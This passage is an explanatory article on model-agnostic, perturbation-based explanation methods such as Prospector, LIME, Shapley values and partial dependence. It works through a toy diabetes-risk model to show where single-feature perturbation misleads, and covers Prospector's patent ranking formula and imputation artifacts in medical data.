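# Prospector and other model-agnostic tools that explain a prediction by perturbing its input features

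## Explaining one prediction by changing its inputs

Perturbation-based explanation explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by changing one or more input values, running the model again and comparing the outputs. If a bank's model rejects a loan application but accepts the same application with a higher income, then income affected the decision. Several well-known tools automate this procedure. Prospector, which Krause, Perer and Ng presented in *Interacting with Predictions* (2016), lets an analyst adjust a patient's values on screen and see how the predicted risk changes. LIME, from the same year, fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on many altered copies of the input. Other methods use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. The simplest method removes one input at a time and measures how the prediction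 changes.

All of these tools treat the model as a *prediction function*, which *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes as a function that takes one row of input and returns a prediction score. Each input variable is a *feature*, such as a patient's glucose level. One complete set of feature values, such as one patient's record, is an *instance*, and a deliberate change to one or more of those values is a *perturbation*. The tools are *model-agnostic*, meaning they work with any kind of model, from a short list of rules to a neural network with millions of parameters, because they need only its inputs and outputs.

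Most types of model already had their own explanation methods when Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, argued for a general method that works with any type. They noted that an organisation that replaces its model with a better one of a different type usually has to replace the explanation method too, and its staff must then learn to read the new explanations. A general method avoids this retraining and also makes it possible to compare two different types of model on the same patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, add that an explanation can use different features from the model's own. For example, it can use words even when the model works on long lists of numbers that represent them. They concede that some domains may require an exact explanation for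 legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there even with good explanation tools.

A *local explanation* gives the reasons for one prediction, whereas a global one lets a person follow the model's whole logic to every possible outcome (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). Local explanations often consist of *attributions*, one number per feature for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's opening example, from the Titanic passenger list, their model gives one passenger a 67% chance of survival, against 32% for passengers in general. The increase comes from the passenger being female. Travelling third class lowers the predicted chance, and being an adult lowers it slightly, so both have negative attributions.

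### A model with two features

A toy model is enough to show how the methods work and where they part ways. It predicts the risk of diabetes from glucose and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres):

$$f(\text{glucose}, \text{BMI}) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if glucose} \ge 126 \text{ mg/dL or BMI} \ge 30 \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Patient | Glucose (mg/dL) | BMI | Predicted risk |
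|---|---|---|---|
| A | 127 | 31 | 0.9 |
| B | 125 | 31 | 0.9 |
| C | 100 | 24 | 0.1 |
| D | 140 | 26 | 0.9 |

The global explanation of this model is the rule itself, which can be found without a tool. The local explanations differ from one another. B scores 0.9 because of BMI alone, and D because of glucose alone. Ribeiro and colleagues list this among the difficulties of their approach, since a flexible model may use a feature in different ways depending on the other features, and local explanations can then be inconsistent. The inconsistency is harmless here because glucose does affect the model's output for other inputs, even though it doesn't affect the prediction for B.

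C, the low-risk patient, is the point of comparison. When a method in this example treats a feature as absent, it replaces that feature's value with C's. These *reference values* are 100 for glucose and 24 for BMI.

### Four choices

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods can each be described by three independent choices: how to remove a feature from the model, which behaviour of the model to study (such as its prediction or the size of its error), and how to condense the results into something a person can read. They combined these choices in new ways to create more than 60 new methods. For a person who wants to understand one prediction, the behaviour to study is normally the prediction itself. Adding two choices that also matter here leaves four: how to remove a feature, which features to change at once, how to condense the results,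 and how to show them.

A tool can change features one at a time or in groups. Trying every group takes a lot of computation, because two features allow four combinations of changed and unchanged, and twenty features allow 1,048,576. On realistic data, a tool that works with groups therefore usually tries only a sample of the combinations.

Most models cannot run on a row with a missing value, so a tool that removes a feature's value must replace it. The simplest replacement is a fixed reference value, such as zero, a grey patch in an image, or C's glucose. A tool can also draw many replacements from *background data*, a set of instances such as the training records, and average the resulting predictions. *GRANITE* (2026), a framework for finding where explanations agree, distinguishes a single baseline input from marginal draws, which ignore the values of the features left in place, and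 conditional draws, which take them into account.

The filler determines what the prediction is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, at the instance (1, 1). Against a reference of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only its value differs from the reference. Neither answer is a mistake. Similarly, if D replaces C as the reference for patient A, the model gives every mixture of A's and D's values a score of 0.9, so all the attributions are zero. This is reasonable, since A and D have the same score and there is no difference to explain.

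The third choice is how to calculate a summary from the responses, such as a plain difference, the weights of a fitted line, or an average over many combinations. The last choice is how to display the explanation, which can determine whether it is useful. In the LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that no user can be expected to understand a prediction with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight. LIME therefore limits the number of features it shows.

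| Method | Features changed | Values put in | Summary | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospector | One at a time | Values from across the feature's range | Predicted risk at each value, plus an importance score per feature | Coloured bars with sliders, sortable by impact |
| LIME | Random groups | Draws from a replacement distribution (tables) or grey patches (images) | Weights of a small linear model in which nearby copies count for more | Bar chart |
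| Single-feature removal | One at a time | A reference value, or many values with the predictions averaged | Drop in the prediction | One number per feature |
| Shapley values | All groups, or a sample | A reference value, or many values with the predictions averaged | Weighted average of the change each feature makes when it joins a group | One number per feature; together they add up to the whole difference |

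The last row covers more than one method. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give every possible value of an absent feature equal weight. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a later and better-known version called SHAP, whose common implementation draws replacement values from background data. Prospector is not among the 26 methods in *Explaining by Removing*, and it fits the scheme only loosely because it doesn't remove features. It moves a feature through its range and shows how the prediction changes.

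### When either feature is enough

Patient A has high glucose and a high BMI. Replacing A's values with C's, alone and together, and doing the same for B and D, gives these predictions:

| Patient | Nothing replaced | Glucose replaced | BMI replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Single-feature removal works well for B. Replacing BMI lowers the score by 0.8 and replacing glucose doesn't change it, so the attributions of 0.8 and 0 match how the model reached its answer. The same is true for D with the features swapped. For A, the score stays at 0.9 when glucose is replaced with 100, because the BMI of 31 is enough, and when BMI is replaced with 24, because the glucose of 127 is enough. Both attributions are therefore zero, even though A's score is 0.8 above C's and only these two features can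 account for the difference.

It would be natural to blame the reference values, but a different patient in C's place would not help. *No* glucose value, however low, changes A's prediction while BMI stays at 31. Averaging over a thousand glucose values drawn from background data gives 0.9 as well, and a sweep through the entire range gives a flat line. The trouble lies in changing one feature at a time. (An analyst at Prospector's sliders can get around it by hand, by dragging glucose down, leaving it there and then dragging BMI.)

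Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrated the same failure with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If the first value is hidden, the answer is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The same reasoning applies to the second value, which leads to the conclusion that neither contributed to the result. They were criticizing the two general explanation methods they knew of at the time, one of which was partly Kononenko's own work. Both methods calculated a feature's contribution as the prediction minus the average prediction across perturbations of that feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko called this approach myopic and warned that it could cause serious errors when features are redundant. Medical records seem likely to have this problem because their measurements overlap.

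Removing one feature at a time gives too little credit when features can substitute for each other, but it counts credit twice when the model needs both. For example, the multiplying model outputs 1 at (1, 1). With zeros as reference values, replacing either input drops the output to 0, so each feature gets a credit of 1. The attributions add up to 2, even though replacing both inputs changes the output by only 1.

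Changing features in combination reveals A's missing 0.8, which appears in the "both replaced" column. For this reason, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed examining every subset of features, with sampling to reduce the computation. Finding the 0.8 doesn't settle how to divide it between glucose and BMI, and LIME and Shapley values use different arithmetic to do so. Combinations also don't remove every oddity from the table. A and B have the same BMI and predicted risk, and their glucose differs by only 2 mg/dL, yet single-feature removal gives BMI an attribution of 0 for A and 0.8 for B.

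### What the numbers describe, and who wants them

B's 0.8 describes the model rather than B's body. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes explanations as, first of all, statistics of functions. An attribution summarizes a function with many inputs, much as an average summarizes a column of data. The 0.8 doesn't show that losing weight would make B less likely to develop diabetes, because a model can use any correlation that helps it predict. Even so, Burkart and Huber (2020) observe in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that importance scores convey a sense of causality to the people who see them.

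Debugging a model requires facts about the model itself. The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of held-out messages right. An explanation showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

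Another reason to explain predictions is trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can compare this with medical knowledge of flu and accept or reject the prediction. But a doctor who sees that Patient A's two obvious warning signs each have an attribution of zero might well lose confidence in a model that is behaving sensibly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people some right to meaningful information about automated decisions, though Guidotti and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about how far that right extends. Some systems don't need explanations. Burkart and Huber give the example of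 aircraft collision avoidance, a problem so well understood that people only require the system to avoid collisions reliably.

People also want to know what to change, as when a rejected loan applicant asks what would have led to approval. Prospector can sort a high-risk patient's features by how much a change in each would lower the predicted risk, greying out values known to be impossible. Changing B's BMI to 29 lowers the model's score to 0.1. No single change does this for A, so a list of one-feature suggestions would be empty, even though lowering both values works. The gap between the model and the world matters most in this use. Whether B's actual risk would fall along with the score is a medical question that rerunning the model cannot answer.

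## How Prospector varies features and ranks them

Krause and colleagues presented Prospector at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and tested it with data scientists trying to detect the onset of diabetes from medical records. *Prospector Heads* (Machiraju, Derry and colleagues, 2024) introduced "prospector heads", small trainable modules that attach to a neural network, but they have only the name in common with Prospector.

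*Data-Driven Healthcare*, Perer's talk on IBM's visual tools for clinical data, criticized the usual report on a predictive model, a list of the top features and their weights. Readers can't tell from the list how different values of a feature affect the prediction, and they can't try anything out. For example, a weight for glucose doesn't show whether the predicted risk climbs steadily with glucose or jumps at 126.

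Prospector puts a new value in one column, leaves the other columns unchanged and runs the model again. An analyst can do this for every patient and average the results to learn how the model behaves in general, or do it for a single patient to learn about one prediction. The two results can look very different.

### The average curve

*Partial dependence* is the average prediction over a dataset after setting one feature to the same value in every row. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001, long before Prospector. If $j$ is the feature, $v$ the value to try and $N$ the number of rows, then

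$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{pred}(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } v)$$

where $x_i$ is row $i$ and $\text{pred}$ is the model. Repeating the calculation for many values of $v$ and joining the results gives a curve.

The four example patients are enough to work this out by hand. The model gives a risk of 0.9 if glucose is at least 126 or BMI is at least 30, and 0.1 otherwise. Setting everybody's glucose to 100, and then to 140, produces these predictions:

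| Patient | BMI | Risk with glucose at 100 | Risk with glucose at 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 31 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 24 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 26 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The partial dependence of glucose is therefore 0.5 at 100 and 0.9 at 140. Trying the values in between shows that it stays at 0.5 below 126 and is 0.9 from 126 up.

The curve correctly shows that glucose matters to this model and where the threshold lies. But the model never outputs 0.5, and no patient's risk rises by 0.4 at the step. Risk rises by 0.8 for C and D and stays the same for A and B.

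Perer's talk has a similar example with eight invented patients, whose records include BMI and glucose level. The model labels each patient sick or healthy instead of estimating a risk. With every BMI set to 30, it labels seven of the eight patients as sick, so the partial dependence at 30 is 7/8. Again, the fraction describes the group and not any single patient.

### One curve per patient

An *individual response curve* shows the prediction for one instance, without averaging over patients, as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing one such curve for every row of the data and called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The single curve is also called "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal", as in *midr* (2025), a paper on a method for interpreting black-box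 models.

The partial dependence curve is the average of all the individual curves. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) point out in *Woodelf++* that an individual curve is the partial dependence curve for a dataset with only one row.

The glucose curves of A and B are flat at 0.9. The curves of C and D start at 0.1 and jump to 0.9 at 126. A doctor who looked only at the average curve and saw that A's glucose was 127, just past the step, would wrongly conclude that a slightly lower reading would reduce A's score.

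Averaging does more damage when a feature pushes different instances in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data from the rule

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \text{noise}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0)$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. When the term is 0, $Y$ falls by 5 for each unit increase in $X_2$, and when it is 1, the slope becomes $-5 + 10 = 5$, so $Y$ rises by 5 instead. All three variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the term is 1 about half the time and the two slopes average out to about zero. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows and fitted a model made of many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve suggested that $X_2$ had no meaningful effect on the predictions, but the individual curves formed two sets of nearly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

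An average curve can also hide differences between real patients. Goldstein and colleagues took 156 people from a clinical trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. They modelled how depressed each person was after 15 weeks, using the treatment and 37 facts about the person, such as age, income and medical history. Switching everybody from one treatment to the other left the average prediction unchanged, so the average curve gave no basis for choosing between them. But the switch changed individual predictions by between −3 and +3 points, a span of almost a fifth of the range of scores in the trial. The model mostly predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married people and from paroxetine for unmarried people.

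Their third case is close to the running example. A model predicted diabetes in 332 Pima Indians from seven measurements, including skin thickness at the triceps, a rough indicator of obesity. The average curve correctly showed risk rising with thickness for the group as a whole, but it was a poor guide to many of its members. Many individual curves stayed flat even at high values, while others rose much more than the average.

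The shapes of the curves in these plots can reveal whether features interact. If a model adds up separate contributions from its features, changing one feature has the same effect on every patient, so the individual curves are parallel and differ only in height. Curves with different shapes are a sign of an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. To make the shapes easier to compare, Goldstein and colleagues shift each curve so that it equals 0 at a chosen starting point. With glucose 100 as the starting point, A and B stay at 0 throughout, while C and D begin at 0 and jump to 0.8.

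A flexible model can also produce crossing curves by fitting noise in its training data. Goldstein and colleagues test for this visually by generating 19 artificial datasets in which the feature has the same effect on everybody, fitting the same kind of model to each one, and mixing the resulting plots with the real plot. If a viewer can pick out the real plot from the 20, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial, but easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones for a model that predicted tasters' scores for white wine from its acidity and other measurements. They call the evidence for an interaction in the wine model modest.

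Drawing every curve clutters the plot when there are thousands of rows, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. The individual curves make the variation visible again, but summarizing it requires another choice, such as which percentiles to draw. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends showing individual curves alongside partial dependence, or splitting the partial dependence plot by the values of another feature, which would separate the married from the unmarried patients in the depression trial.

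A local explanation avoids the clutter because it concerns only one patient. Near the end of their paper, Goldstein and colleagues suggested drawing the curve of a single new observation for each feature in turn, to see how sensitive the prediction is to each. Prospector's patient view does essentially this and adds a ranking.

### Scanning one patient

*Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models*, an IBM patent, describes the local procedure step by step. Its inventors are Krause, Ng and Perer. IBM applied for the patent in May 2016 and received it in June 2022. It uses medical terms, but a "patient" can be anything that a list of features describes.

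The program first builds an index. It reads the whole database and lists, for each feature, every value that occurs in any patient's record. For a measurement that varies smoothly, the index can hold a range instead. If LDL cholesterol in the database runs from 80 to 450 mg/dL, the program may try any value in between, such as 96.7, even if no patient has exactly that reading. Either way, the scan stays within values that real patients have. (A value that is ordinary by itself can still be unrealistic in combination with the rest of a patient's record.)

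The program then makes a copy of the patient for each indexed value of each feature, changing only that one value, and runs the model on every copy. If the four example patients are the whole database, the index contains four glucose values and three BMI values. Patient B, with a glucose of 125 and a BMI of 31, gets seven copies:

| Feature varied | Value in the copy | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
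| Glucose | 100 | 0.9 |
| Glucose | 125 (B's own) | 0.9 |
| Glucose | 127 | 0.9 |
| Glucose | 140 | 0.9 |
| BMI | 24 | 0.1 |
| BMI | 26 | 0.1 |
| BMI | 31 (B's own) | 0.9 |

The glucose rows are points on B's individual response curve for glucose, and the BMI rows are points on B's curve for BMI. The index determines the copies without any randomness, so scanning the same patient again with the same model and database gives the same result. Guidotti and colleagues describe Prospector as making random perturbations, which does not match this procedure.

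The last step turns the predictions into a ranking. IBM's inventors define the *local importance* of a feature in terms of the smallest change in its value that has the largest effect on the predicted risk. Taken literally, this asks for two things that conflict, since a larger change often has a larger effect. A formula settles how to trade one against the other. If $x_j$ is the patient's own value for feature $j$, and $x$ is another value from the index, then the score of $x$ is

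$$s_j(x) = \bigl|\text{pred}_j(x) - \text{pred}_j(x_j)\bigr| \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_j\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac{(x-x_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $\text{pred}_j(x)$ is the prediction for the copy with the value $x$, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the feature across the database. The program looks for the $x$ with the highest score. (The patent's explanation of the symbols swaps $x$ and $x_j$. This makes no difference to the result, because the formula is symmetric in the two.)

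The part between the bars is how far the prediction moves. The rest is a bell curve centred on the patient's own value, so nearby values count for more. Relative to the curve's peak, the weight is 0.61 at one standard deviation from the patient's value, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. A change of two standard deviations must therefore move the prediction about 4.5 times as far as a change of one to score higher.

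For patient B, every glucose value scores zero because changing glucose never changes the prediction. Lowering BMI to 26 or to 24 reduces the risk by the same 0.8, but 26 is closer to the patient's actual BMI. The standard deviation of BMI among the four patients is about 3.1, which gives 26 a relative weight of 0.27 and 24 a weight of 0.08, so the formula selects 26. If the index held a continuous range for BMI, the formula would select a value just under 30.

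Prospector calls this winning value an *impactful change*, meaning a small alteration with a large effect on the prediction. The winning score is the natural measure for ranking the features. By that measure, BMI comes first for B and glucose last.

The patent also covers two variations. One keeps the sign of the difference, so the program can search separately for changes that lower the predicted risk and changes that raise it. This version is needed to help a high-risk patient, since the version above might suggest a change that raises the risk. The other fixes the size of the effect in advance, for example a drop of 0.3, and finds the smallest change that achieves it.

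### What the formula favours

If a patient's response curve is a straight line with slope $b$, a change of size $d$ moves the prediction by $|b|d$, and its score is proportional to $|b|\,d\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma_j^2}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $d = \sigma_j$, so the suggested change is one standard deviation however steep the line is. For a model that adds up straight-line effects, such as an ordinary linear regression, every patient gets a suggestion of the same size for a given feature, as long as the index extends that far. The suggestions become specific to the patient only where the response has steps or bends, as B's does at a BMI of 30.

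At that distance the score equals $0.242\,|b|$, because the $\sigma_j$ in front of the bell curve cancels the $\sigma_j$ from the size of the change. The ranking therefore depends on the slope per unit, which changes with the choice of units. For example, patient C has a glucose of 100 and a BMI of 24, and either raising glucose to 127 or raising BMI to 31 would take C's risk from 0.1 to 0.9. Laboratories in some countries report glucose in mmol/L, which makes the number for the same reading 18 times smaller than in mg/dL.

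| Change to C | Rise in risk | Relative weight | Score, glucose in mg/dL | Score, glucose in mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose from 100 to 127 mg/dL | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.0039 | 0.070 |
| BMI from 24 to 31 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |

BMI ranks above glucose for C when glucose is measured in mg/dL, but below it when glucose is measured in mmol/L, even though the patient and the model's behaviour are the same. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation beforehand would solve the problem, and glucose would then rank first in both cases. Changing the units doesn't affect which value is chosen *within* a feature, because it multiplies all the scores for that feature by the same amount.

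The weighting works worse for yes/no features. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so switching the diagnosis off for a patient who has it counts as a move of ten standard deviations. The weight is then around $e^{-50}$, which puts the diagnosis at the bottom of the ranking even if it alone raised the patient's risk from 0.1 to 0.9. For a diagnosis that half of all patients have, the weight is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, which is usable. Medical records contain many rare diagnoses, so a tool that followed the printed formula exactly would need a separate rule for them.

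None of this affects the response curves, which contain only the model's predictions, so an analyst who doubts the ranking can go back to the curves.

### How many predictions it takes

The amount of work is easy to count: the number of patients, times the number of features, times the number of values per feature. Perer's talk mentions a diabetes project with 4,000 patients. With 100 features and 50 values each, a scan of all of them needs

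$$4{,}000 \times 100 \times 50 = 20{,}000{,}000$$

runs of the model. A single patient needs only $100 \times 50 = 5{,}000$. If one prediction takes a tenth of a millisecond, then the full scan takes about 33 minutes and the single patient takes half a second. The patent allows the program to stop after one patient, and for a person sitting in front of a screen this is the sensible way to use it.

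Averaging the 20 million predictions over the patients also gives the partial dependence curves for all 100 features, without running the model again. Wettenstein and colleagues give the same count for the straightforward method of calculating partial dependence, which scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, still uses. Their own method for models made of decision trees was up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn on a dataset with 400,000 rows.

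It does this by reading the structure of the trees, which Prospector can't do and still work with any type of model. Reading the trees also lets the program look up every threshold in the model and draw a curve that is exact for all possible values. A tool with access only to inputs and outputs can locate a step only to within the spacing of the values it tries. The index for the four patients contains glucose values of 125 and 127, which narrow the threshold to a 2-unit range. If it contained only 100 and 140, an analyst would know only that the risk jumps somewhere between them.

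### The screen

Prospector displays each feature as a coloured bar. Position along the bar represents the feature's value, and the colour there represents the predicted risk at that value. The bar contains the same information as a line plot but is compact enough for many features to fit on the screen in a scrollable list. A circular label on each bar marks the patient's value. Krause and colleagues call this a "partial dependence bar" even when it concerns one patient, although it then shows that patient's individual response curve rather than an average.

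For patient B, the glucose bar would be a single colour. The BMI bar would change colour at 30, with B's label just to the right of the change. This is easier to understand than an attribution of 0.8, and more informative, because the analyst can see how far B is from the threshold.

The analyst can drag a label to another value and watch the prediction change immediately. This creates a fictional patient record that is not in the data. If the analyst drops the label on an impossible value, which is greyed out, it snaps back to the last possible one. This safeguard is useful, but it works only if someone has entered the limits, and it applies to one feature at a time.

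Buttons at the top change the order of the bars. The analyst can sort by the model's own feature weights, if it has any, by local importance, or by impactful changes. Sorting by impactful changes also adds a white label to each bar at the suggested value, so the analyst can compare it with the patient's current value. The order matters when there are hundreds of features, since few people will scroll to the end of the list.

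### Values that matter only together

Perer's talk illustrates the patient view with one of the invented patients, who has a BMI of 22, a glucose level of 160 and a predicted risk of 0.95. Changing BMI to 20 and glucose to 140 lowers the predicted risk to 0.45. The example demonstrates the sliders well, but these two predictions aren't enough to establish what caused the drop of 0.50. All of it might come from glucose, or from BMI, although doctors consider both 22 and 20 healthy. Or neither change might have any effect without the other. Telling these possibilities apart takes two more predictions, one with only BMI changed and one with only glucose changed.

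Prospector's automatic scan changes one feature at a time and never both together, so it finds no change to suggest for patient A. Both of A's bars are one solid colour, and the two features responsible for A's high risk would be at the bottom of a list sorted by local importance, along with the teeth and eyebrows.

An analyst can still find the answer by dragging both labels by hand, but dragging the first produces no response. The analyst will probably put that label back and try the next feature, which will produce no response either. Somebody who knows about diabetes might think of trying glucose and BMI together. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and the display doesn't show which to try.

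A program could scan all the pairs automatically. With 50 values per feature, each pair has 2,500 combinations, so one patient would need about 12.4 million predictions. That is fewer than the 20 million needed to scan single features across all 4,000 patients, and it would take around 20 minutes at a tenth of a millisecond per prediction. Scanning pairs would work for A, but it would fail for a patient with three sufficient risk factors, just as scanning single features fails for A. Scanning all triples would take about 20 billion predictions. Searching only the features that already rank highly would save time but exclude A's glucose and BMI, which both rank last.

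Averages over the dataset offer a cheaper hint. Partial dependence works for two features at once, by setting both to chosen values in every row, and the result shows whether their effects simply add up. Wettenstein and colleagues give a formula for the difference. For two features it is

$$\text{interaction} = \text{PD}_{\text{both}} - \text{PD}_{\text{glucose}} - \text{PD}_{\text{BMI}} + \text{average prediction}$$

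The average prediction for the four patients is 0.7. Giving everybody A's glucose of 127 raises the average to 0.9, and so does giving everybody A's BMI of 31. If the two effects added up, making both changes would raise the average by 0.4, to 1.1. Making both changes only raises it to 0.9, so the interaction is $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.7 = -0.2$. The interaction is negative because the effects overlap, so either change produces some of the increase that the other would. Partial dependence can detect this overlap when A's own curves can't, because the data include patients such as C, whose prediction changes when only one feature is changed.

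Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) make the same criticism in *FINCH*, that Prospector can't show interactions among several features. Their own tool also starts from an average curve. It draws the curve for one feature over the whole dataset, then redraws it using only the rows that resemble the patient in a second feature, then in a third, and so on, so the user sees how each added feature changes the curve. For A, the glucose curve over everybody would have a step, and the curve over people with a BMI near 31 would be flat. The comparison would show that A's BMI makes glucose irrelevant, but only if the user chose BMI as the second feature.

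## Prospector in use and the interactive tools that followed

Krause and colleagues evaluated Prospector in a case study in which five data scientists used it for four months while working on models to predict the onset of diabetes in 4,000 patients. To improve their models, the data scientists had to find faults that an accuracy score doesn't reveal. A published example of such a fault concerns blood glucose.

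### A false dip in risk

Most patients had no glucose reading on record, and their missing values were filled in with the average of the known readings. A sensible model trained on these data should predict more risk at higher glucose, but when Krause and colleagues plotted the partial dependence curve for glucose, it dipped at the average reading. The filled-in values explained the dip, as a histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly the average value.

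A hypothetical example shows how the valley forms. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients never had a glucose test because they seemed healthy, and only 5% of them develop diabetes. The other 400 have an average glucose of 110 mg/dL. Of the 40 whose readings are very close to 110, 20% develop diabetes. Filling in the missing values with the average produces 640 rows at or very near 110, and 30 + 8 = 38 of these patients, or about 6%, develop diabetes. A flexible model will therefore predict about 6% at 110 and about 20% just below and just above it.

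That prediction is about right for the 600 untested patients but much too low for the 40 whose glucose really is 110. These errors barely reduce the model's overall accuracy because there are far more untested patients.

The valley would also spoil Prospector's suggestions. For a patient with a reading of 115, Prospector could recommend moving to 110 to reduce the risk, because the change is small and its effect is large. The whole curve would show that the risk rises again below 110, but an analyst who looked only at the suggestion would mistake an accident of data preparation for medical advice.

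The same fault turned up independently in intensive-care data. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) modelled the risk of death using the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Clinicians often check this by pinching a fingertip and watching how fast the colour returns. If it returns quickly, they don't measure the ratio. As a result, 60% of the patients had no value, and the missing values were filled in with the average of the rest, 323.6. The risk curve fell sharply at about 323, although a real ratio of 323 indicates impaired lungs and healthy patients have ratios near 1,000.

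Chen and colleagues used a model that mostly adds up one curve per feature, so they could read the curves without perturbing the inputs. They also wrote a program to look for abnormal spikes at the average value. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features, including one whose spike they had missed by eye.

They recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, so that the model can treat untested patients separately. This is better than editing the curve afterwards, because no single risk at 323 can be right for both the untested patients and the truly ill ones. But a separate code can mislead an analyst who changes values with a slider. In a set of pneumonia records, 91% of patients had no heart rate, coded as 0, and no patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. With no data in the normal range, the model predicted elevated risk there. It would be accurate for patients coded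 0, but an analyst who dragged one of their heart rates to a healthy 80 would see the predicted risk rise. Earlier users of those records had not noticed the problem.

More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can hide the fault. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each missing P/F ratio from the patient's other measurements. Both produced estimates that were too low, because they learned from patients who were ill enough to be tested. The errors were spread over ratios from 0 to 800 instead of concentrated at one value, so there was no conspicuous dip for an analyst to notice. A smooth response curve is therefore weak evidence that the underlying data are sound.

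The histogram matters as much as the curve here, because the curve alone can't show whether a valley is a real medical effect. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends lining up the two plots by feature value so users can see how many records support each part of the curve. Two of the experts it cites warned that people who know little about AI may struggle to relate the two plots.

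### The limits of a case study

The glucose fault was real, and anyone with the data could check its cause. A few examples like this are enough to show that specialists can find real errors with Prospector, but a case study with one team has no comparison group, so it can't show that Prospector is better than the alternatives. A plain histogram of the glucose column would also have shown the tall bar at the average, and a careful data scientist might have guessed the cause from it.

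Readers also can't tell from a list of faults found how many the team missed. Measuring that requires a model with a known fault and a group of people who haven't been told about it. Krause and colleagues called their examples "initial anecdotal evidence" that people can interpret an accurate model without simplifying it, and they asked for proper user studies.

### From one explanation to thousands

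Prospector's patient view is impractical for reviewing 4,000 patients because an analyst has to open them one at a time. Krause's next projects still explained single predictions but sorted the explanations into groups, so an analyst could see which reasons were common across a model's predictions and how often each reason led to a mistake.

In *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations*, Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues (2017) presented Rivelo, an early interactive tool for analysts who use models that somebody else developed. It handles models that choose between two answers based on yes/no features, such as whether a word appears in a text. They demonstrated it on a model that classified Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or negative. Because the developers did this themselves, it provides even less evidence than the Prospector study about whether the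 tool helps other people.

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, applied the idea in a hospital. In their paper, an explanation is the smallest set of features whose removal changes the model's answer. They considered using Prospector or LIME to find these sets, but both give only approximate answers. Prospector treats the features as independent and combines changes found one at a time. They instead adapted an algorithm by Martens and Provost, which removes the feature that changes the prediction most, then the next, until the answer changes.

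The running example shows why they had to adapt the original algorithm. Suppose the toy diabetes model receives two yes/no features, "high glucose" and "high BMI", and predicts high risk if either is present. Patient B has only high BMI, so removing it changes the prediction, and the explanation is "high BMI". Patient A has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so the original algorithm stops without finding an explanation.

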